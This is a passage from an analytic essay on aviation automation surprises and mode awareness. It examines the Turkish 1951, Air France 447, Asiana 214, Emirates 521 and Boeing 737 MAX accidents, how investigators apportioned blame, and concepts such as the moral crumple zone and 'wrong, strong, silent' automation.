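In 2004, Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued that when researchers and investigators explain such events with terms like "complacency" and "situation awareness" (knowing what is going on and what is likely to happen next), they merely relabel the outcome. For example, an investigator sees that a crew missed something important and calls this a loss of situation awareness. The report then gives that loss as the reason the crew missed it, which adds nothing to what the investigator already knew.

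Mode awareness is particularly open to this criticism because it includes predicting what the automation will do. A crew that is surprised by the automation has, by definition, failed to predict its behavior, so saying that the crew was surprised because it had lost mode awareness is close to saying that it was surprised because it expected something else.

Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008 that researchers can measure these concepts and use them to predict how people will perform. One way to measure mode awareness is to hide the displays during a simulated flight, ask the pilot which mode is active and compare the answer with the true mode. Because the pilot answers before anything has gone wrong, the answer doesn't depend on the outcome. Researchers can then check whether pilots who answer wrongly go on to make more mistakes, and would have reason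 to doubt the concept if the answers predicted nothing.

This is a good defence of the concept in experiments. The pilots in altitude mode were in the wrong mode for some time before the descent point, and researchers could in principle have checked during that time whether they knew it. The same study shows why a single "awareness" score would be too coarse, because it would group pilots who never saw the code with pilots who saw it but did not know what it meant.

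The defence works less well for accident reports. After a fatal crash, investigators usually can't ask the pilots which mode they thought they were in. They have to infer it from what the pilots did, and the reasoning easily becomes circular. SA Technologies listed the Strasbourg crash in a presentation as a "possible mode awareness error". The word "possible" was justified, because only one of the French commission's two preferred explanations involved losing track of the mode.

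Investigators can also stop too early once they have a label for what went wrong. *Perspectives on Human Error* says that the search for causes tends to stop at the people closest to the failure, and gives accidents involving pilots and automation as an example. Sarter and Woods, who did much to popularize the term "mode awareness", shared this concern. In their A320 study, they called a lack of mode awareness a symptom, not simply a pilot problem.

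Investigators have often described a crew's monitoring as "inadequate" or "insufficient", which labels the failure without explaining it. Jarvis's recordings suggest that in some of these accidents both pilots may have been monitoring, but watching the same things. This explanation could be tested and found wrong, and an airline could act on it by dividing the instruments between the pilots.

"Loss of mode awareness" can be made just as specific. An investigator who uses the phrase should also be able to name the mode the crew believed was active, the evidence for that belief, and why the displays did not correct it.

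## 2009–2016: Four accidents with the flight system in an unexpected state

The flight recorder on the Boeing 737-800 that crashed near Amsterdam in 2009 stored about 1,100 measurements, compared with 62 on Eastern 401, so investigators could follow the aircraft's modes and thrust levers second by second. They still had to infer what the crew believed, because none of the pilots survived. In two of the four accidents in this section, the pilots survived and could tell investigators what they had expected the aircraft to do.

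### Turkish Airlines 1951: a height of minus eight feet

Turkish Airlines Flight 1951 stalled on approach to Schiphol on 25 February 2009 and crashed in a field 1.5 kilometres short of the runway. Nine of the 135 people aboard died, including the three pilots. The captain was instructing the first officer, who was flying, and a safety pilot sat behind them to point out anything they missed.

The aircraft had two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground by timing how long a radio signal takes to bounce back. According to the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010), the left altimeter was giving a height of minus 8 feet and marking it as valid, and tests never established why. The first officer's display and the engaged autopilot used the right altimeter, which was correct. The autothrottle used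 the left one whichever pilot was flying, and would have switched to the right one only if the left had registered an error.

During the last seconds of a landing, the autothrottle brings the engines to idle in a mode that the flight mode annunciator (FMA) shows as "RETARD". The mode engages when

- the radio height is below 27 feet,
- the flaps are extended beyond 12.5 degrees,
- the autothrottle is in a speed mode,
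- the aircraft is not holding a selected altitude or flying to one.

At 2,000 feet, with a false height reading and the flaps at 15, apparently only altitude hold kept the mode from engaging. The crew then selected vertical speed mode to begin descending.

| Time | Height (feet) | Airspeed (knots) | Autothrottle mode | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:24:09 | 2,000 | 175 | Speed | Aircraft lines up with the runway |
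| By 10:24:23 | 2,000 | 168 | RETARD | Crew selects vertical speed; levers go to idle |
| 10:24:46 | 1,300 | 169 | RETARD | Aircraft reaches the glide path from above |
| 10:25:10 | 900 | 158 | RETARD | Crew selects full flaps |
| 10:25:23 | 750 | 144 | RETARD | Speed falls below the selected value |
| 10:25:38 | – | 126 | RETARD | Frame around the speed figure turns amber and flashes |
| 10:25:47 | 460 | 107 | RETARD | Stall warning shakes the control columns |
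| 10:25:56 | – | – | Off | Pilot pushes levers fully forward, after the stall |

The problem began with incorrect height data on one side of the aircraft. The autothrottle used this data and reduced thrust for landing, while the autopilot, which had the correct height, kept raising the nose to stay on the glide path. From 750 feet, the aircraft lost 37 knots in 24 seconds.

The crew knew something was wrong with the altimeter. The captain had said "radio altimeter" after a false landing gear warning, and the safety pilot mentioned the fault 71 seconds before the stall warning. But they had no way of knowing that the fault affected the thrust. Boeing's documents for pilots suggested that with the right autopilot engaged, the equipment on the right was in control, and no manual or course mentioned the autothrottle's link to the left altimeter. The Dutch Safety Board called the result an "automation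 surprise". Sherry and colleagues had said that no accident report cited this as a factor. The accident also closely fits the three-condition account, since the crew had not asked for idle thrust, did not know about the link and had only one word on the display to alert them.

The crew also missed the falling speed, even though the airspeed display was correct. According to the Board, this was because idle thrust looked normal at first. Controllers had turned the aircraft towards the runway so late that it was above the glide path and had to descend and slow down at the same time. For about 75 seconds the autothrottle did what the crew wanted, though for the wrong reason. After that, the pilots had to notice that the thrust was *not* increasing. The 747 pilots in the wrong vertical navigation mode had faced a similar difficulty.

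All three pilots were occupied with the landing checklist during the remaining 25 seconds. The Board also criticized the display, a vertical strip of numbers that takes longer to interpret than the angle of a needle on a round dial. When the captain called "500 feet", a figure he could have read on the right of the display, the left showed about 125 knots, 19 below the selected speed. The Board admitted it was still unclear why nobody noticed the low speed.

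The Board was more confident about callouts, stating that announcing mode changes had been shown to improve awareness. Turkish Airlines required these callouts, but some of its pilots only checked the modes silently, and this crew's recording contains none. In one study the Board cited, a 737 simulator test by Björklund and colleagues, pilots made most callouts before looking at the display, and a callout made that way would not have helped this crew.

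When the control columns shook to warn of a stall, somebody, probably the first officer, pushed the thrust levers about halfway forward. The captain took over, the first officer apparently let go, and the autothrottle pulled the levers back to idle within about a second. Nine seconds passed between the warning and full thrust. Simulator tests showed that immediate full thrust would have saved the flight. Once the aircraft had stalled, it needed 500 to 800 feet to recover but had no more than 450.

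Boeing had examined this danger in 2004, after RETARD engaged at 2,100 feet on one flight and 1,200 feet on another. It concluded that pilots would have enough warning to step in. Some evidence supports this view. The same aircraft had similar trouble on each of the two days before the accident, and the Board learned of four more cases afterwards. All six crews disconnected some of the automation and landed safely. But in the four cases the Board learned of afterwards, the aircraft were on a stable approach, where idle thrust would have looked out of place. Boeing's assumption failed on the accident flight, where the approach concealed the fault.

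Software introduced in 2006 compared the readings of the two altimeters and blocked the mode if they differed by more than 20 feet. The software did not work with the older type of autothrottle on about 1,200 aircraft, including this one, and tests after the accident showed that it did not always prevent the problem with newer autothrottles.

### Air France 447: a stall warning that stopped during the stall

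Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, fell from 35,000 feet into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. The fall took about four and a half minutes (Flight Safety Foundation, 2012).

The aircraft measures airspeed with pitot probes, small tubes that face the oncoming air. Ice crystals blocked them, the measured speeds disagreed, and the autopilot disconnected. The flight controls also changed from "normal law" to "alternate law". On an Airbus, a computer sits between the pilot's sidestick and the control surfaces. In normal law it prevents a stall even if the pilot pulls the stick fully back, but in alternate law it does not.

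The investigation by the French agency BEA gives this sequence, in minutes and seconds after the autopilot disconnected:

| Time | Airspeed information | State of the system | Crew action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Captain's side drops from about 275 to 60 knots | Autopilot off, alternate law | Pilot flying takes over and pulls the nose up |
| 0:11 | Unreliable | Alternate law | Other pilot says they have lost the speeds |
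| 0:46 | About 215 knots, becoming valid again | Continuous stall warning begins | Pilot flying selects full thrust and keeps the nose up |
| 1:40 | Invalid | Stall warning stops | Captain has just come back to the cockpit |
| About 2:15 | Valid again | Stall warning returns | Pilot flying has lowered the nose |
| 4:23 | – | – | Aircraft hits the sea |

The aircraft had climbed to nearly 38,000 feet and lost speed before it began to fall. A wing stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets it, becomes too large. According to *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019), the angle should have been about 3 degrees and the wing would stall at about 10, but the angle reached 41.

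At such an extreme angle, air no longer enters the pitot probes properly, and the measured airspeed can fall below 60 knots. The computers treated angle-of-attack readings as invalid below that speed, so the stall warning stopped even though the aircraft was more deeply stalled than before. When the pilot lowered the nose, which is the correct way to recover, the measured speed rose above 60 knots, the readings became valid and the warning sounded again. A pilot who judged his actions by the warning would have concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake.

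The automation correctly disconnected when it had no reliable speed, but it handled the angle of attack badly, discarding readings that would have shown the stall. The crew misunderstood what the aircraft was doing more than which mode it was in. Nobody identified the stall, although the warning had sounded continuously for 54 seconds and the altimeter reading was falling by about 10,000 feet per minute with the nose raised and plenty of thrust available.

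Whether this accident was an automation surprise is debatable. One could call the pilot's first action a mode error, because pulling the stick back is safe in normal law and dangerous in alternate law. But there is no evidence that he was relying on normal law's protection, and his colleague said aloud that they were in alternate law. A crew member at Bangalore had also named the mode correctly.

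There is a strong case that the first minute was a failure of manual flying. After losing reliable airspeed readings, the crew had to do little more than keep the pitch and thrust near their cruise values, and there was a procedure for unreliable airspeed. The BEA's *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) compared the flight with more than a dozen others on which the probes had iced up. Those crews did not always follow the procedure either, but they kept control. The two copilots had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed. A pilot with that training might have avoided the crash even with the same automation, and a better mode display would probably have made little difference.

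That argument weakens as the flight goes on. The BEA listed possible reasons the crew failed to recognize the stall, and several concern feedback. The first stall warnings were brief and could have seemed false, and no visual display confirmed them. The flight director's bars also disappeared and came back several times, sometimes with a nose-up command. A crew with better feedback might have recovered from the bad handling of the first minute, since the aircraft was still above 30,000 feet.

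Air France 447 therefore fits the narrow definition poorly. The system announced the action that started the emergency, and the pilots soon understood it, but they could not follow the behaviour of the aircraft and its warnings. The accident is not good evidence that pilots lose track of modes, but it does belong among those in which the crew's understanding of the situation was incompatible with the machine's representation of it.

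### Asiana 214: an autothrottle that no longer held the speed

On 6 July 2013, Asiana Flight 214, a Boeing 777, struck the seawall in front of a runway at San Francisco. Three of the 307 people aboard died. The pilot flying was an experienced captain who was new to the 777, and the instructor beside him was on his first flight in that role. The weather was clear, but the radio beam that normally guides aircraft down to this runway was out of service.

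The flight lined up with the runway 14 nautical miles out, and the crew accepted a controller's instruction to keep 180 knots until five miles from the runway, according to SKYbrary's *B772, San Francisco CA USA, 2013*. This left the aircraft too high. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected flight level change mode, which climbs or descends to the altitude set on the panel. The crew had already set 3,000 feet, the altitude for an abandoned landing, so the aircraft began to climb. The pilot flying disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle, and the autothrottle changed to a mode called HOLD.

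| Height (feet) | Airspeed (knots) | Autothrottle mode | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1,500 | About 170 | HOLD | Pilot flying takes manual control, engines at idle |
| 500 | 137 | HOLD | Speed is correct but still falling; descent is too fast |
| About 200 | About 120 | HOLD | Crew becomes aware of the low speed and path |
| Below 100 | 103 at the lowest | HOLD until the crew adds thrust | Crew tries to go around, too late |

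In HOLD mode, the autothrottle leaves the levers where they are. The name is easy to misread as meaning that the mode holds a speed. The mode resembles the throttle hold on the 737-300, which many pilots in the 1993 simulator study failed to anticipate during takeoff.

The pilot flying told investigators that he had expected the autothrottle to keep the speed from getting too low, a reasonable generalization from most of its other modes. The 777's autothrottle can even "wake up" and engage by itself when the aircraft becomes too slow, but it does not do this in HOLD. The pilot had correct information about the aircraft's state. The FMA showed HOLD, the displayed airspeed was accurate, the thrust levers were at idle under his hand, and the lights beside the runway showed that the aircraft was getting too low.

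The mechanism was almost the same as at Bangalore 23 years earlier, since flight level change, like the A320's open descent, uses pitch to control speed. In both accidents, one flight director also stayed on. At Asiana, the instructor switched off the other pilot's but not his own, which was an informal habit at the airline. If both had been off, the autothrottle would have gone back to controlling speed.

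The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014) also shows that this hazard was known before the accident. An Asiana ground instructor had warned trainees about it. During certification of the Boeing 787, which has a similar autothrottle, an FAA test pilot objected that the autothrottle did not activate automatically in this situation, and European regulators raised the same concern. Boeing responded mainly by adding a note to the manual.

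At 500 feet the airspeed was exactly right, so a pilot who glanced at it would have found nothing wrong. But the speed was falling and the engines were at idle, which together meant that the speed would soon be too low. The Flight Safety Foundation describes the indications that crews usually use to judge an approach as deceptive at this point.

### Emirates 521: a switch that did nothing

Emirates Flight 521, a Boeing 777-300, was landing at Dubai on 3 August 2016. All 300 people aboard got out of the burning aircraft, but a firefighter died. The following account comes from the investigation by the United Arab Emirates' General Civil Aviation Authority, which published its final report in 2020.

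The aircraft floated along the runway in a changing wind, and its right main wheels touched down about 1,100 metres past the threshold. A recorded voice warned of a long landing. The commander decided to go around and pressed the go-around switch on the thrust levers, which normally makes the autothrottle push the levers forward. But the switch stops working once the wheels have touched down.

| Seconds before impact | Height (feet) | Airspeed (knots) | Autothrottle mode | Event |
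|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 0 | About 160 | IDLE | First wheels touch the runway |
| 19 | 0 | – | IDLE | "Long landing" alert; commander starts the go-around |
| 15 | 0 | – | IDLE | Aircraft lifts off again |
| 9 | – | – | IDLE | Crew selects landing gear up |
| – | 85 | 134 | IDLE | Aircraft stops climbing and begins to sink |
| 3 | – | – | Thrust mode | Commander pushes the levers fully forward |
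| 0 | 0 | 125 | – | Aircraft hits the runway, wheels partly retracted |

The aircraft climbed to 85 feet on the speed it already had. The commander thought it had never touched down. If that had been true, pressing the switch would have been correct and should have increased thrust. The aircraft's sensors had correctly detected the ground contact, so only the crew was mistaken about the aircraft's state.

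The switch lockout is there to prevent full thrust if a pilot knocks the switch while slowing down on the runway. At Nagoya, the system responded to a go lever that the first officer had operated by accident. Here the commander pressed the switch on purpose, but the system didn't respond, and he got no alert that his command had failed.

The FMA still showed IDLE, the engine displays still showed low thrust, and the levers had not moved. The go-around procedure required the crew to check the thrust, but they missed that step. They did carry out the visible steps, changing the flaps and raising the landing gear, while the tower gave them a new clearance. Emirates did not require mode callouts during landing below 200 feet, and its go-around procedure did not include any.

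Unlike the Turkish crew, these pilots had no long period in which idle thrust looked right. About 16 seconds passed between the failed command and their late push on the thrust levers. Even a pilot who fully understood the lockout could have made the same mistake if they hadn't felt the touchdown. Teaching the rule would therefore help less than making a thrust check a habit in every go-around, regardless of what the switch is supposed to do.

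### How investigators divided the causes

The official reports on all four accidents mention crew, training and equipment, but they arrange them differently.

| Accident | Crew | Training and documentation | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish 1951 | Missed the falling speed, continued an unstable approach, recovered too late | No recurrent practice in stall recovery; manuals silent on the altimeter link | Autothrottle acted on one false height; low-speed cues easy to miss |
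| Air France 447 | Pulled the nose up, did not use the airspeed procedure or recognize the stall | Little practice in manual flying at altitude or with stall warnings | Probes iced up; stall warning and flight director could mislead |
| Asiana 214 | Mismanaged the descent, did not monitor speed, went around late | Manuals and courses described the autothrottle inadequately; little practice in visual approaches | Complex links between autothrottle and autopilot |
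| Emirates 521 | Did not check thrust or scan the instruments | No practice with the switches locked out; policy of relying on the autothrottle | No alert for the inactive switch or the mismatch in thrust |

In the Asiana case, the NTSB included four crew failures in the probable cause, among them the pilot's "unintended deactivation of automatic airspeed control", and listed the system's complexity first among the contributing factors. The Emirates investigators also listed the missing alerts as a contributing factor. The Dutch Safety Board began its main conclusion with the altimeter and ended with the crew. All of these elements were necessary for the accidents to happen as they did, so their order reflects a judgement about what pilots ought to be able to handle, which investigators cannot settle with recorder data.

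The parties to the Asiana investigation disagreed on this point. In its submission, Boeing argued that the aircraft had worked as expected and had not contributed to the accident, and that the crew had failed to control speed, thrust and path. Asiana accepted that its crew had not kept a safe speed, but blamed inconsistent autothrottle logic that removed the low-speed protection without adequate warning. Both had an interest in the outcome. Christopher Hart, the NTSB's acting chairman, took a position between them. In a statement quoted by Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NTSB*, he said the crew had "over-relied on automated systems without fully understanding how they interacted". He added that the human must be the boss even in a highly automated aircraft. Manufacturers and airlines can improve pilots' understanding of the automation, but Hart's second remark still makes the pilots responsible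 for the flight.

Accident reports' recommendations differ from their lists of causes because investigators can find that a crew failed to monitor the speed, but only a manufacturer, an airline or a regulator can change the conditions for the next crew. Of the 27 recommendations that the NTSB issued after the Asiana crash, 15 went to the FAA, four to Asiana and two to Boeing. These counts understate Boeing's part, because one of the recommendations to the FAA was to require Boeing to develop better training on autothrottle modes and when the autothrottle activates automatically. The Dutch Safety Board addressed three of its 11 recommendations to Boeing alone and two to Turkish Airlines. It also asked regulators and Boeing to study an audible low-speed warning.

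Readers still drew opposite messages from the Dutch report. Albright, in *Turkish Airlines 1951*, complained that the investigators had blamed Boeing's design and mentioned the crew almost as bystanders. Lacagnina (2010), summarizing the report for the Flight Safety Foundation, opened with the pilots' failure to heed the falling speed. A decade later, after the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, the New York Times reported that the Dutch investigators had played down expert evidence against Boeing. *Boeing's responsibility 'buried' in safety report on fatal 2009 Turkish Airlines crash*, published by Duvar English, relayed that claim. The published report openly criticizes Boeing, saying that the company could reasonably have recognized the danger and should have told airlines and pilots, so the more plausible complaint is about the report's emphasis.

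### The moral crumple zone

In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system can become a "moral crumple zone". When the whole system fails, the nearest person takes the blame despite having had only limited control. This protects the technology's reputation, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

Elish developed the idea from accidents at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and on Air France 447. At Three Mile Island in 1979, operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. They had no direct reading of the water level, and managers had tolerated a clogging filter for weeks. Early headlines nevertheless attributed the accident to human error. For Air France 447, she contrasts the mix of causes the BEA found with American news coverage that focused on the pilots and mentioned the faulty probes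 late in the story.

She also offers an explanation for this. Regulators certify an autopilot as a piece of equipment, so if it disconnects as designed and gives the pilot the specified time to take over, it counts as having worked correctly. No certificate covers how well the pilot and the autopilot work together, so when that fails, only the pilot can be found at fault. American law also makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, even when computers do most of the flying. The manufacturers used the same reasoning when they replied that a system had "performed as designed".

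Elish gives the Therac-25 as an example of automation whose accidents did not produce a crumple zone. This radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its operators could not tell that it had malfunctioned, and by the time the accidents became public, months of inquiry had already implicated the manufacturer.

One objection to applying the concept to these four flights is that the pilots had a good deal of control. At San Francisco and Dubai, either pilot could have pushed the levers forward much earlier, and the engines would have responded. At Amsterdam, the crew could have disconnected the autothrottle, as six other crews did. Three of the four cockpits displayed correct airspeeds throughout. Elish concedes that even the Air France 447 pilots "had sufficient information to react", though she argues that the system had left them poorly placed to use it. If "limited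 control" covers people who have working controls and correct instruments but don't use them, it could excuse almost any operator error.

Elish's evidence is also mainly about public blame. The BEA says in its report that it does not apportion blame or liability, and all four investigations found causes beyond the cockpit. A crew can appear first in a list of causes because its actions came last before the crash. To show that the pilots were blamed more than their control justified, Elish would need an independent measure of that control, which she does not provide.

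The concept still applies to part of the Turkish accident. The pilots could not have known which altimeter controlled their thrust, and when one of them pushed the levers forward, the autothrottle pulled them back. Blaming them for not foreseeing RETARD would be unfair in the way Elish describes. Blaming them for missing a 37-knot loss of speed is easier to defend, though the late turn and the checklist make the lapse easier to understand. Since both judgements apply to the same crew within two minutes, it is more useful to ask what the pilots could have known and done at each point than to give a single verdict on the whole flight.

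## 2018–2024: The Boeing 737 MAX and a system missing from pilots' knowledge

The crew of Turkish 1951 knew about the autothrottle that cut their thrust in response to false sensor data. On the Boeing 737 MAX, false sensor data set off a system that pilots had never heard of. Lion Air Flight 610 dived into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard. Boeing and the FAA then warned airlines about the fault, but it recurred on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people aboard.

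### What MCAS did

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and at a high angle of attack they tend to lift the nose. Near a stall, a pilot should have to pull harder on the control column to raise the nose further, but on the MAX the required pull did not increase enough. To correct this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the horizontal stabilizer to push the nose down. MCAS could activate only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted, and it would rarely do so on a normal flight.

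KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), by Indonesia's transport safety committee, explains the cycle:

1. One of two flight control computers is in charge on each flight. It reads the angle of attack from the sensor on its own side and ignores the other.
2. If the reading is above a threshold, MCAS moves the stabilizer nose-down for up to about ten seconds.
3. If the angle then falls, MCAS moves the stabilizer back.
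4. A pilot can stop or reverse the movement with the electric trim switches on the control wheel.
5. Five seconds after the pilot releases the switches, MCAS activates again if the reading is still too high.

A false reading stayed high however far the nose dropped, so the cycle repeated. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, or about 2.4 degrees in nine seconds. With the flaps up, the pilots' switches moved it at only about 0.2 degrees per second, so undoing a nine-second activation took about 12 seconds. Boeing assumed pilots would trim all the way back each time. If a pilot trimmed for only five seconds, the next activation started with the stabilizer about 1.4 degrees further nose-down than before.

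MCAS also changed the effect of a familiar action, pulling back on the control column. On earlier 737s, this stopped any electric trim that was pushing the nose down. MCAS had to be able to push the nose down while the pilot was pulling back, so Boeing disabled this cutoff whenever MCAS was active.

### Lion Air 610: a crew that had been told nothing

The day before the accident, a mechanic in Denpasar replaced the aircraft's left angle-of-attack sensor. The new one read about 21 degrees too high. On the next flight, to Jakarta, the stick shaker vibrated the control column continuously from takeoff to warn of a stall. The captain gave control to the first officer, then compared the instruments and decided his own were wrong. The aircraft failed to climb properly three times, and an off-duty pilot in the cockpit warned that it was diving.

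The captain then used the stabilizer trim cutout switches to disconnect the trim motor. The crew flew on to Jakarta, adjusting the stabilizer with a hand-turned wheel. In the logbook, the captain reported that airspeed and altitude readings had disagreed and that a warning light for the control feel system had come on. He did not mention the stick shaker, the stabilizer or the cutout switches, so the next crew could not learn from the log what had worked.

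On the accident flight, the stick shaker started as the nose lifted off. MCAS first activated when the flaps retracted, about two minutes later. The captain asked for the flaps again, and extending them happened to disable MCAS for more than two and a half minutes. The flaps then went back up without any recorded discussion, and MCAS began activating again.

Over the next five minutes, the captain countered MCAS 21 times while the first officer looked for the unreliable airspeed checklist, read it and talked to controllers. The captain then asked him to take over, apparently without explaining how much trimming the aircraft needed. The table begins 12 seconds later, and a lower stabilizer figure means more nose-down trim.

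| Time (UTC) | Stabilizer command | Position afterwards (units) | First officer's pull (pounds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23:31:00 | MCAS, 8 seconds | 3.4 | – |
| 23:31:08 | First officer, 1 second | 3.5 | – |
| 23:31:15 | MCAS, 3 seconds, then first officer, 1 second | 2.9 | 65 |
| 23:31:19 | First officer, 4 seconds | 3.4 | – |
| 23:31:27 | MCAS, 8 seconds | 1.3 | 82 |
| 23:31:36 | First officer, 2 seconds | 1.3 | – |
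| 23:31:43 | MCAS, 4 seconds | 0.3 | 93 |

The position had been 5.4 units before the first of these activations. KNKT suggested that the captain's training or experience had taught him to keep trimming until the column felt light, and that the first officer's training or experience had not. The captain's corrections may also have hidden the problem from the first officer, much as the autopilot's corrections had hidden the problem on China Airlines 006.

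### Ethiopian 302: a crew that had been told the remedy

Within two weeks of the Lion Air crash, Boeing issued a bulletin and the FAA issued an emergency directive. Both warned that a false angle-of-attack reading could cause repeated nose-down trim, and told pilots to follow the existing procedure for a runaway stabilizer, which includes using the cutout switches. Boeing's bulletin described the symptoms but did not name MCAS. The company named it in a message to airlines a few days later.

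According to the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), the airline recorded that it had carried out the directive by changing the flight manual. This shows that the warning was in the manual, but not that the pilots had practised the procedure. The captain had taken a computer-based course on the differences between the MAX and earlier 737s, and his last simulator check was four weeks before the Lion Air crash. The first officer had flown 361 hours in total.

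Shortly after takeoff, the left sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees while the right one showed about 15.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Stabilizer position (units) |
|---|---|---|
| 05:38:44 | Left sensor fails; stick shaker starts | About 5.6 |
| 05:39:23 | Autopilot engages at the third attempt, for 32 seconds | Moves to 4.6 |
| 05:40:00 | First MCAS activation, 9 seconds | 2.1 |
| 05:40:14 | Captain trims nose-up for 2 seconds | 2.3 |
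| 05:40:22 | Second activation, 7 seconds; captain then trims for 9 seconds | 2.3 |
| 05:40:38 | Crew most likely moves the cutout switches | 2.3 |
| 05:40:43 | MCAS sends a third command, but the stabilizer stays still | 2.3 |
| 05:41:47 | First officer tries the manual trim wheel and says it isn't working | 2.3 |
| 05:43:11 | Electric trim is on again; two brief nose-up inputs | 2.3 |
| 05:43:21 | Fourth activation, about 5 seconds | 1.0 |
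| 05:43:44 | Recordings end | – |

The first officer twice suggested using the cutout switches, and the crew used them within 40 seconds of MCAS first activating. This stopped MCAS but left the stabilizer well nose-down. For the next two and a half minutes, the pilots had to pull on the column with an average force of 94 pounds.

The engines stayed near takeoff thrust throughout. The two sides of the aircraft were calculating different airspeeds, so the flight management computer stopped sending valid commands to the autothrottle. No alert warned the pilots of this. The flight mode annunciator kept showing "ARM" when it should have changed to "N1", so a pilot had to notice that the code had not changed. The airspeed passed the 340-knot limit, and an overspeed warning sounded while the stick shaker was still active.

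### Why this was not mode confusion

In earlier accidents, pilots misread a mode or misunderstood what it did. The Lion Air crew had no way to know about MCAS, because their manuals and training did not mention it and the annunciator had no code for it. Trippe and Mauro thought pilots should know certain things about every mode, but these pilots could not have learned any of them about MCAS, however well they studied the aircraft.

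All three conditions that Woods and Sarter had described were present. MCAS acted without a command, the pilots' mental model did not include it, and the feedback was a turning trim wheel. The wheel was a poor clue because pilots were used to seeing it turn. On every 737, an older function called speed trim also moves the stabilizer by itself, mostly during takeoff and climb.

A more direct cue was missing because of a software error. Boeing intended every MAX to display "AOA DISAGREE" when the two sensors' readings differed by 10 degrees or more for 10 seconds. But the message worked only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack indicator, which about 20 percent of airlines had bought. Boeing found the error in 2017, concluded that it did not affect safety and scheduled a fix for 2020. The message required no action from pilots, which supports Boeing's view that it was only supplementary.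 But KNKT argued that if the message had appeared, the crew of the previous flight would probably have logged it and mechanics would then have checked the sensor.

By the second accident, pilots had a description of the symptoms and a switch to use, but Boeing had not told them in its bulletin that MCAS worked only with the flaps up and the autopilot off. A pilot who knew this could have considered extending the flaps again, if the speed allowed it.

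### Wrong, strong, silent and difficult to direct

Sidney Dekker and David Woods used the two accidents to describe a general risk. In *Wrong, Strong, and Silent*, Dekker and Woods (2024) build on a warning from 1950 by the mathematician Norbert Wiener about "literal-minded" machines. A machine of this kind cannot tell whether its model of the world matches the world it is in. Their description of such automation has four parts:

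- **Wrong** means that its actions suit its model of the situation but not the real situation. MCAS would have responded correctly if the angle of attack had really been that high.
- **Strong** means that it has the authority to act on its own. MCAS could move the whole stabilizer and do so repeatedly.
- **Silent** means that people cannot easily see what it is doing, why, or what it will do next.
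- **Difficult to direct** means that people cannot easily change what it is doing without giving up the automation altogether.

Dekker and Woods also criticize where engineers drew the boundary of the system. If "MCAS" means only the software, it worked as designed and a sensor failed, but the system itself failed if it includes the sensor, the alerts and the pilots' means of control. Because Boeing had not treated MCAS as safety-critical, relying on a single sensor seemed acceptable. Dekker and Woods recommend that companies list the misbehaviour of powerful automation as a major failure in every risk analysis and test program.

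Dekker and Woods's fourth term needs some qualification here. The Lion Air captain repeatedly interrupted MCAS with a thumb switch, so pausing it was easy. Stopping it permanently required disconnecting the electric trim, which was also the pilots' fastest way to reverse what MCAS had done. Dekker and Woods conclude that the Ethiopian crew could recover only by switching the trim motor back on, but this understates the effect that reducing thrust earlier could have had. Their paper is an analysis of accidents, so it can't show how often automation with these four properties causes harm.

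### Was the existing procedure enough?

Boeing had a serious argument for leaving MCAS out of the manuals. A pilot doesn't need to know why the stabilizer is moving in order to stop it, and 737 pilots already had a memorized procedure for a runaway stabilizer. The Lion Air crew that landed safely in Jakarta used the cutout switches without knowing that MCAS existed.

American and French investigators made a related argument about the second crash. The Ethiopian report blamed repeated MCAS commands and, according to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, called the activation "unrecoverable". The Ethiopian bureau left out the NTSB's comments, so the NTSB (2022) took the unusual step of publishing them itself. It complained that the report gave too little attention to human performance. It agreed that MCAS was part of the cause but thought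 correct use of trim and thrust would have saved the flight. The recorder data give this some support, since the crew pressed the electric trim switches only briefly after getting electric trim back and never reduced thrust.

The procedure could therefore work, but Boeing's safety case also depended on crews choosing it quickly. Both crews faced a continuous stick shaker, conflicting speeds and altitudes, and several cautions, none of which mentioned the stabilizer. On Lion Air 610, the alerts pointed to the checklist for unreliable airspeed. In one step of that checklist, the crew compares the airspeeds once the aircraft is in trim and stable, and distrusts an indicator that differs by more than 20 knots. The aircraft was never stable, and the difference was about 15 knots. The procedure for a runaway stabilizer applied to continuous movement, but MCAS moved the stabilizer intermittently.

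Boeing's assumption about reaction time was also weak. Congressional investigators reported in 2020 that Boeing had expected pilots to respond within about four seconds, although one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator. In four seconds, MCAS moves the stabilizer about 1.1 degrees. The Lion Air captain first trimmed against it after 11 seconds and the Ethiopian captain after 14, and by then MCAS had moved the stabilizer more than 2 degrees. The Ethiopian captain was already pulling on the column before he trimmed, so his first reaction came sooner. Later in the Lion Air flight, the captain usually trimmed within three to seven seconds, which suggests that surprise caused the initial delay.

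The last step of the procedure is turning the trim wheel by hand, which gets harder as the load on the stabilizer grows. Air loads rise roughly with the square of airspeed, so they are about 1.85 times as large at 340 knots as at 250 knots. Pulling back on the column adds to the load. The first officer gave up after a few seconds, which doesn't prove that the wheel couldn't be turned, but he was trying under some of the worst conditions. The high thrust had helped create those conditions, so this evidence supports both sides.

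One of the three crews that faced this fault kept control, with help from a third pilot. Three cases are too few to estimate a success rate, but this is a poor result for a procedure that was supposed to make the failure manageable.

### What changed

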